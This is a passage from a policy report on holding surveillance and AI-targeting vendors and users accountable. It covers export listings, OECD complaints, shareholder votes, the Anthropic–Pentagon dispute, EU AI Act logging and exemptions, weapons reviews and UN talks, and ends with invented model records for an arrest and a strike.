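There is even less evidence that the listing reduced abuse. The listing came more than two years after the mass detentions began, when the police already had their cameras. China says it had emptied the training centres by the end of 2019, but the timing also fits other explanations, such as foreign publicity or a shift from camps to prisons. The clearest change was narrower and came in late 2024, when Hikvision reportedly closed five Xinjiang subsidiaries that the United States had listed in March 2023. By then the surveillance network had been running for years, and other Chinese companies could maintain it.

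Supporters can still argue that a listing keeps American companies from helping the supplier and warns foreign buyers about it. Those are reasonable grounds for a listing, but it should be judged by those aims, which are more modest than freeing people in Xinjiang.

### A complaint about Gamma International

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich democracies, has incorporated the UN principles into its guidelines for multinational companies. Every government that adopts the guidelines must run a "national contact point", an office that handles complaints. It usually offers mediation and may publish its findings, but it cannot fine anyone or order a company to hand over documents.

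In February 2013, Privacy International and other groups complained to the British office about Gamma International, a British company. They alleged that it had supplied Bahrain with FinFisher, spyware that the authorities used against activists. Gamma would not confirm who its customers were. In its final statement, published two years later, the office said it could not verify the sale to Bahrain. But it found that Gamma had no adequate human rights policy or due diligence, and recommended changes. When it followed up a year later, it saw no evidence that Gamma had made them.

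The complainants got an official finding without having to prove that the spyware had harmed anyone, which a court would have required. But a company that refused to answer avoided the most serious allegation and paid nothing.

German prosecutors had powers that the British office lacked. In 2019, campaign groups filed a criminal complaint alleging that FinFisher's companies in Munich had exported spyware to Turkey without a licence. Investigators raided the companies' offices in 2020, the companies became insolvent in 2022, and prosecutors charged four former managers in 2023. The charge concerned the missing licence, so prosecutors did not have to connect the spyware to a particular victim. Export rules can therefore work much better against a vendor in the country that enforces them than a listing does against a Chinese company with a large home market.

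### Shareholder votes and exclusions

Shareholders can ask a company to investigate itself, or they can sell their shares or threaten to sell them. At Microsoft's 2025 annual meeting, more than 26 per cent of votes supported a proposal for a report on whether its human rights checks work. Investor Advocates for Social Justice's *Ineffective, Inadequate, and Improper* (2026) says that the investors behind a new version, due for a vote on 8 December 2026, hold over $300 million in shares, compared with $80 million the year before. That is still a tiny part of a company worth trillions of dollars. Such proposals are normally advisory, so even a majority vote would not oblige Microsoft to publish anything, although managers are usually reluctant to ignore a majority.

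According to a co-filer of the Microsoft proposal, 56 per cent of non-insider investors at Palantir voted for a human rights impact assessment. Palantir's founders hold special shares that can give them just under half of all votes, so a proposal can fail even when most outside investors want it.

Selling shares is simpler but often achieves less. In October 2024, the Norwegian fund manager Storebrand sold Palantir shares worth about $24 million because it feared the company's work for Israel could involve it in violations of the law of war. Other investors bought the shares, Storebrand gave up its vote, and Palantir's share price roughly quadrupled over the following year. Excluding a company does keep the fund's clients from profiting from it and can draw attention to its conduct. It is more likely to hurt a small vendor that needs new money than one whose shares are in high demand.

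### Who should decide which uses are acceptable

Vendors often argue that elected governments, not suppliers, should decide how to use technology within the law. When employees objected to a US Army contract in 2019, Nadella said that Microsoft would not withhold technology from institutions that citizens of democracies had elected to protect their freedoms. By September 2025, Smith was telling staff that "we decide what products and services to offer to our customers".

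The argument has force because nobody elected Microsoft's managers, and a supplier could switch off the software an army depends on in the middle of a war. It is weaker when the people at risk have no vote. Palestinians in Gaza and the West Bank cannot vote in Israeli elections, and Iranians cannot vote in American ones. The argument also assumes that somebody will stop an unlawful use, but most courts cannot hear a case about an air strike. Under the UN principles, a government's approval does not remove the company's responsibility.

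In early 2026, the Pentagon and Anthropic, which makes Claude, publicly disputed how the military could use AI. Anthropic's Pentagon contract, worth up to $200 million, barred mass surveillance of Americans and weapons that select and attack targets with no human involvement. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wanted AI contracts to allow any lawful use. Pentagon officials said they did not intend to use AI for either purpose, but would not give a contractor a say over lawful operations. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, answered that current models were too unreliable for fully autonomous weapons, and that the law had not caught up with what AI can reveal about people from data the government buys.

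On 27 February, President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, with up to six months to phase them out. Hegseth said he would label the company a supply chain risk, a designation meant to protect the military from suppliers an enemy might exploit. Within hours, OpenAI announced an agreement with the Pentagon and said the agreement included similar limits. Anthropic sued, and in March a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the measures as likely retaliation for the company's public stance. In April, an appeals court in Washington refused to suspend a separate designation while it considered the case.

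The Pentagon had the right, like any customer, to end the contract and hire another vendor. The designation went further by threatening Anthropic's business with other defence contractors. If the government can punish vendors that way for setting limits, fewer will carry out the second step of due diligence.

The disputed limits were also narrow. The war with Iran began the day after Trump's order, with the military reportedly still using Claude within Maven. Neither limit would have covered the strike on the school in Minab, because people approved the target. Neither would have covered surveillance of people outside the United States, and Anthropic had said that it supported lawful foreign intelligence work. A vendor chooses its own limits, and they apply only to its own contracts. Congress could pass legal limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons that would bind every supplier and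 meet the Pentagon's objection that elected officials should decide.

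## Rules that require records, reviews and remedies

A law can bind every vendor. It can also require police and armies to record whether anyone used the software, what it returned and who checked the result. Many claimants have lacked these records. EU law will impose part of this duty on police from December 2027, but no treaty imposes a comparable duty on armies.

### Biometric uses that the EU AI Act bans

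The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, regulates AI according to the risk of each use. It bans a few uses, and most of these bans have applied since February 2025. Nobody may build a facial recognition database by indiscriminately collecting pictures from the internet or security cameras, as Clearview AI did. The Act also bans software that infers someone's race, religion or politics from biometric data, with some exceptions for police, and software that predicts crimes purely from a person's profile or personality.

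Police may use live facial recognition in public places only to find missing people or victims of crimes such as kidnapping, prevent an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack, or find suspects in listed serious crimes such as murder. A watchlist of suspected shoplifters would not qualify. The country must first pass a law allowing such use, and a judge or independent authority must approve each use. In an emergency, police can start first and apply for approval within 24 hours. Police must also assess the effects on fundamental rights and register the system, according to the text quoted by the law firm Mishcon de Reya. A court could later use these documents to check whom the police were looking for and why.

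### Logs and checks for retrospective searches

The Act allows retrospective face searches but classifies them as high-risk, which imposes duties on both the vendor and the operator. *Article 12*, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires the system's logs to record at least when each use began and ended, the database searched, the input that led to a match, and the people who verified the result.

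The women suing in Maine could have learned from a log like this whether agents had searched for their faces. It would be less useful to someone arrested over a false match, because the minimum list does not include the similarity score, the threshold or the other candidates, so an investigator could not tell how strong the match was. The *12 records guide* (2025) from AESIA, Spain's AI supervisor, also lists a record's context and purpose among its usual contents, but the guide is not binding.

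Operators must normally keep the logs for at least six months. That may be too short, since Robert Dillon sued nearly two years after his arrest in Florida. The European Commission's *Article 26* also requires police to document every retrospective search in the relevant police file, whatever the search's purpose. Regulators can ask to see this entry, but police can withhold "sensitive operational data", and the article doesn't specify what the entry must contain.

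When police search for a particular suspect or convicted person, they must also get approval from a judge or another authority within 48 hours. They do not need approval for the "initial identification of a potential suspect" based on verifiable facts linked to the crime. That exception probably covers a detective trying to identify an unknown thief from a picture, which is how most of the known wrongful arrests in the United States began.

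Police also may not rely solely on the software's output to make a decision that harms someone legally. This would rule out an arrest like Alain Vizcay Osorio's, if his account is right, but a line-up held after the match might satisfy the rule. Detroit's settlement is stricter because it bars police from seeking an arrest warrant based only on a match and a line-up.

Public bodies must assess a high-risk system's effects on fundamental rights before first using it, including who might be harmed and how people can complain. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), which amended the Act, lets them reuse parts of their data protection assessment. Reusing them saves work but can copy a mistake from one document into the other. In the Bridges case, South Wales Police had based its data protection assessment on a wrong view of Article 8.

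Some data-fusion platforms may not be subject to any of these duties, because the Act's definition of AI is not meant to cover software that only carries out rules written by people. Much of China's IJOP seemed to work that way, and a European platform that flagged drivers under a similar fixed rule might not count as AI.

### The delay until 2027, and for some systems 2030

The duties for high-risk systems were due to start on 2 August 2026. In July, the EU postponed them to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, including those for law enforcement, according to the National Law Review. For high-risk AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices, the duties start on 2 August 2028.

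Late technical standards were partly responsible for the delay. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, records that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026, they had published one standard for high-risk AI. Vendors can reasonably object to building a logging system before they know what will count as compliance.

That does not explain why police should have until 2 August 2030 to make older systems comply. The extra time applies to any model that a vendor first sold before December 2027, unless its design changes significantly. A police force could install new copies of an old product in 2029 without yet having to meet the logging rules. National governments could close this gap, because the Act lets them pass stricter laws on retrospective face searches.

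### Complaints, explanations and compensation

Anyone who believes a vendor or operator has broken the Act can complain to a national regulator. The Act doesn't entitle the complainant to a decision or compensation, and each country decides whether its regulators can fine public bodies. People can also ask an operator to explain the part a high-risk system played in a decision that significantly affected them, though other laws may restrict this right.

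Both routes depend on people knowing that someone used the software. Operators must generally tell people when a high-risk system helps make decisions about them. For police, however, the Act relies on an older directive that lets countries delay or omit this information to protect an investigation. Equality bodies and similar authorities may be better placed to investigate. Under the 2026 amendments, they can request documents through the regulator, which must get them from the vendor or operator if necessary.

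Compensation has to come from other laws. In 2022, the European Commission proposed a directive that would have let courts order the disclosure of evidence about high-risk AI and, in some cases, presume that a fault had caused the harm. It withdrew the proposal in 2025. A revised product liability directive treats software as a product and also provides for disclosure, but it covers deaths, injuries, damaged property and lost data, not loss of liberty. Someone wrongly arrested would usually still have to sue the police under national law.

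The AI Act does not cover systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. Lavender and the Maven Smart System would therefore be exempt even if a European army used them. If police used the same software to investigate crimes, the Act would apply to that use.

### The Council of Europe's AI convention

The Council of Europe opened a broader treaty on AI and human rights for signature in September 2024. Countries outside Europe can join it, and the United States and Israel were among the first to sign. However, a signature alone does not bind a state to the treaty's terms.

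Countries that ratify the convention must ensure that public bodies document AI systems that could significantly affect human rights. People affected should receive enough information to contest a decision and have an effective way to complain. The convention does not specify what logs must contain or how long records must be kept, so its value depends on the laws each country passes. It also creates no court where an individual can bring a case.

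The convention does not cover national defence, and governments need not apply it to activities that protect their national security interests, though those activities must still respect international law. The exemption could also affect surveillance, because governments often describe border checks and the monitoring of protesters as national security work.

### Weapons reviews and the US directive

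Article 36 of the First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires a state that develops or adopts a new weapon, means or method of warfare to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. Reviewers might examine how far a missile usually lands from its aiming point, but for targeting software they would need to know how often it is wrong, where, and with what data.

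Human Rights Watch warns that armies are adopting AI faster than they can test it, and that data from one war may not apply well to another. Britain deployed a prototype of ASGARD, a digital targeting network, in a NATO exercise about four months after awarding the contract. It is much safer to find errors in an exercise than in a war, but four months leaves little time to test how the system performs in different terrain or against an enemy who tries to deceive it.

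It is disputed whether Article 36 covers decision-support systems. On a narrow reading, the bomb is the weapon and software that only recommends a target is an office tool. On a broader reading, a scoring tool combined with a 20-second check is a method of warfare because together they determine whom the army attacks. The broader reading makes more sense for systems like Lavender, since the choice of target can matter more to civilians than the choice of bomb.

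States do not have to publish their reviews. Neither the United States nor Israel has joined the protocol, although the United States reviews weapons under its own policy. A review also takes place before anyone uses the system, so Maven could have passed one and still displayed an outdated record of the school in Minab.

US Directive 3000.09, on autonomy in weapon systems, has a similar gap. The version issued in January 2023 requires weapons to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It also requires realistic testing, and senior officials must approve certain autonomous weapons before development and again before use. Software that recommends a target for a person to approve does not by itself trigger that senior approval. The directive is also internal policy, so it gives victims no right to sue.

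Congress may narrow the gap. *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (Hudson, 2026) describes a House defence bill for 2027 that would make the Pentagon extend its AI policy to systems that influence target development, weapon choice and recommendations to attack. In September, witnesses told Congress that human approval may not be enough to keep people in control of AI-enabled decisions, according to *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026).

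### How the UN talks ended

The November 2026 review conference of the UN weapons convention showed how hard it is to agree on binding rules even for autonomous weapons. Austria, Brazil, Mexico and four other states led the push for a treaty. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 supporters in *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*, though JURIST describes that figure as including states that were only open to negotiating. The United States preferred voluntary rules, and Russia argued that the existing law of war was enough.

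The conference decides by consensus, so any of its 128 member states can block a text. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how delegates weakened the proposal during the last night. At about 2 a.m., the draft still proposed to "negotiate" an instrument that included "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both terms. By 3.30 a.m., the draft said "elaborate" instead and omitted the prohibitions and restrictions.

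The Swiss president of the conference called the result a significant step forward, but the International Committee of the Red Cross regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate a treaty. Løvold, who is critical of the outcome, concludes that states wanting binding rules will have to pursue them elsewhere. States did this with the treaties on landmines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008, though the United States, Russia, China and Israel never joined either one.

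The UN General Assembly decides by majority vote and has taken up military AI more broadly, including software that supports decisions. Its resolution 80/58 of December 2025 led to informal talks in Geneva in June 2026, where Human Rights Watch called for an immediate moratorium on basing targeting decisions on AI until states have safeguards in place. The Assembly can't impose a moratorium because its resolutions on such matters are not binding. It could still ask states to agree on what a targeting record should contain, which might be easier than agreeing on which weapons to ban.

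### Pauses, audits and disclosure

Hudson proposes a "civilian stop rule" for the United States. Credible evidence of grave civilian harm would trigger a temporary suspension of the AI system in comparable missions, an independent review of the data and approvals, and a public explanation of what the system did. The idea comes from software engineering, where some teams stop releasing new features once a service has failed too often. The Red Cross has also recommended reviews after attacks, and retesting or suspending systems when their reliability or legality is in doubt.

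The main objection is that a pause could lead to more deaths. Hudson says that Maven supported almost all of the roughly 13,500 US strikes in Iran, so suspending the whole platform would have disrupted the campaign, and officers might have used slower and less accurate methods instead. An enemy could also invent civilian deaths to trigger a pause.

A narrower rule would avoid much of this. After Minab, the military could have suspended attacks on buildings whose records nobody had checked against a recent image, while still attacking targets it had recently checked. An exception could cover troops under fire. The suspension also should not depend on the military's own finding, because that would reward it for investigating slowly. The US military took almost 11 months to accept that it had killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi.

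The need for speed is a weaker objection to keeping records. Software can log its own output and which files a reviewer opens, without delaying anyone. People would have to type their reasons, but if that took three minutes per strike, an army carrying out 200 strikes a day would need ten hours of staff time a day.

Secrecy is a more serious problem, because a full record could expose an informant or reveal what a satellite can see. But an army can keep a record without publishing it. Inspectors with security clearance could read the full file, and a judge could examine disputed parts in private. The army could also deposit each file's hash with an outside body on the day of the strike. That body could later show whether anyone had altered the file, without reading it.

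Independent auditors could compare thousands of records to find patterns that no single file can show, such as how long reviewers spend on each target, how often they reject the software's recommendation, and whether mistakes cluster around one database. The auditors would need the power to choose which files to read, since an army that selected the sample could leave out its worst cases.

### A model record for an arrest

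The table sets out what police should record when a face search contributes to an arrest. The case is invented.

| Field | Example entry | In the EU's minimum log? |
|---|---|---|
| Time and purpose | 3 March, 10.02 to 10.04; theft from a shop | Time only |
| Image | Shop camera picture, and the brightened copy used in the search | The searched image, if it led to a match |
| Database | 2.1 million custody photographs | Yes |
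| Software and threshold | Version 5.2, no threshold | No |
| Results | 20 candidates with scores; the arrested man came first | No |
| Reviewers | Two named officers, who compared the faces separately | Names only |
| Evidence for the match | A witness picked him from a line-up held after the search | No |
| Evidence against it | His phone was 200 miles away | No |
| What the judge saw | A warrant application that disclosed the search and all the evidence | No |
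| Notice | Police told him about the search on the day of his arrest | No |

A defence lawyer could see from this record that the match was weak, because police had searched without a threshold and held the line-up only after the search. Police should not have made the arrest, given the phone evidence.

An officer in a hurry might prefer not to mention the phone. If the form requires evidence against the match, the officer has to enter it or submit a false record. A false record would help a claimant show that police had misled the judge, and it would weaken the officer's claim to qualified immunity.

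Police should keep the record until the deadline for a lawsuit has passed, which is two or three years in most American states. But the results also identify 19 people who were never suspects. Police could protect them by storing reference numbers instead of photographs and restricting who can look up the numbers.

### A model record for a strike

A strike record needs more detail about what the attackers knew, because that largely determines whether the attack was legal. This example is also invented.

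| Field | Example entry | What it helps to establish |
|---|---|---|
| Target and reason | A warehouse believed to hold rockets | Whether the attackers aimed at a military objective |
| Software at each stage | An image model flagged lorries; a ranking model put the building 12th of 240; no AI chose the weapon | How the software contributed |
| Version and known errors | Image model 3.1; one flag in eight was wrong in the last test | What risk the commander knew about |
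| Data and dates | Target entry four years old; satellite image five days old | Whether the intelligence was out of date |
| Files opened | The reviewer read the entry for 90 seconds and did not open the image | Whether anyone verified the target |
| Civilians and military advantage | Up to two civilian deaths expected; about 30 rockets destroyed | Proportionality under the law of war |
| Approval | The commander's name, time and reasons, and any objections | Who was responsible |
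| Outside help | Phone data from an ally; technical support from the vendor | Whether another state or a company assisted |
| Aftermath | Reports of eight civilian deaths; inquiry opened the next day | Whether the army investigated promptly |

The entry for each stage should include an explicit note when no AI was used. Otherwise an empty field could mean either that nobody used AI or that nobody recorded its use. CENTCOM's answers about al-Rawi's death left the same uncertainty. The system should automatically log which files are opened, and the commander should enter the reasons before the attack, when the death toll is still unknown.

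The army would also need to preserve the satellite image. If it showed families living in the warehouse, the reviewer's failure to open the image would be strong evidence that the army had not taken feasible precautions. Opening the image might not have changed the decision if it showed only lorries.

The army could tell the relatives of the dead that it had attacked the warehouse, that software had recommended the target and that the reviewer had not opened the latest image. The relatives would not need the whole file, but the army should also tell them how to claim compensation and how to ask an independent inspector to check its account against the full record.
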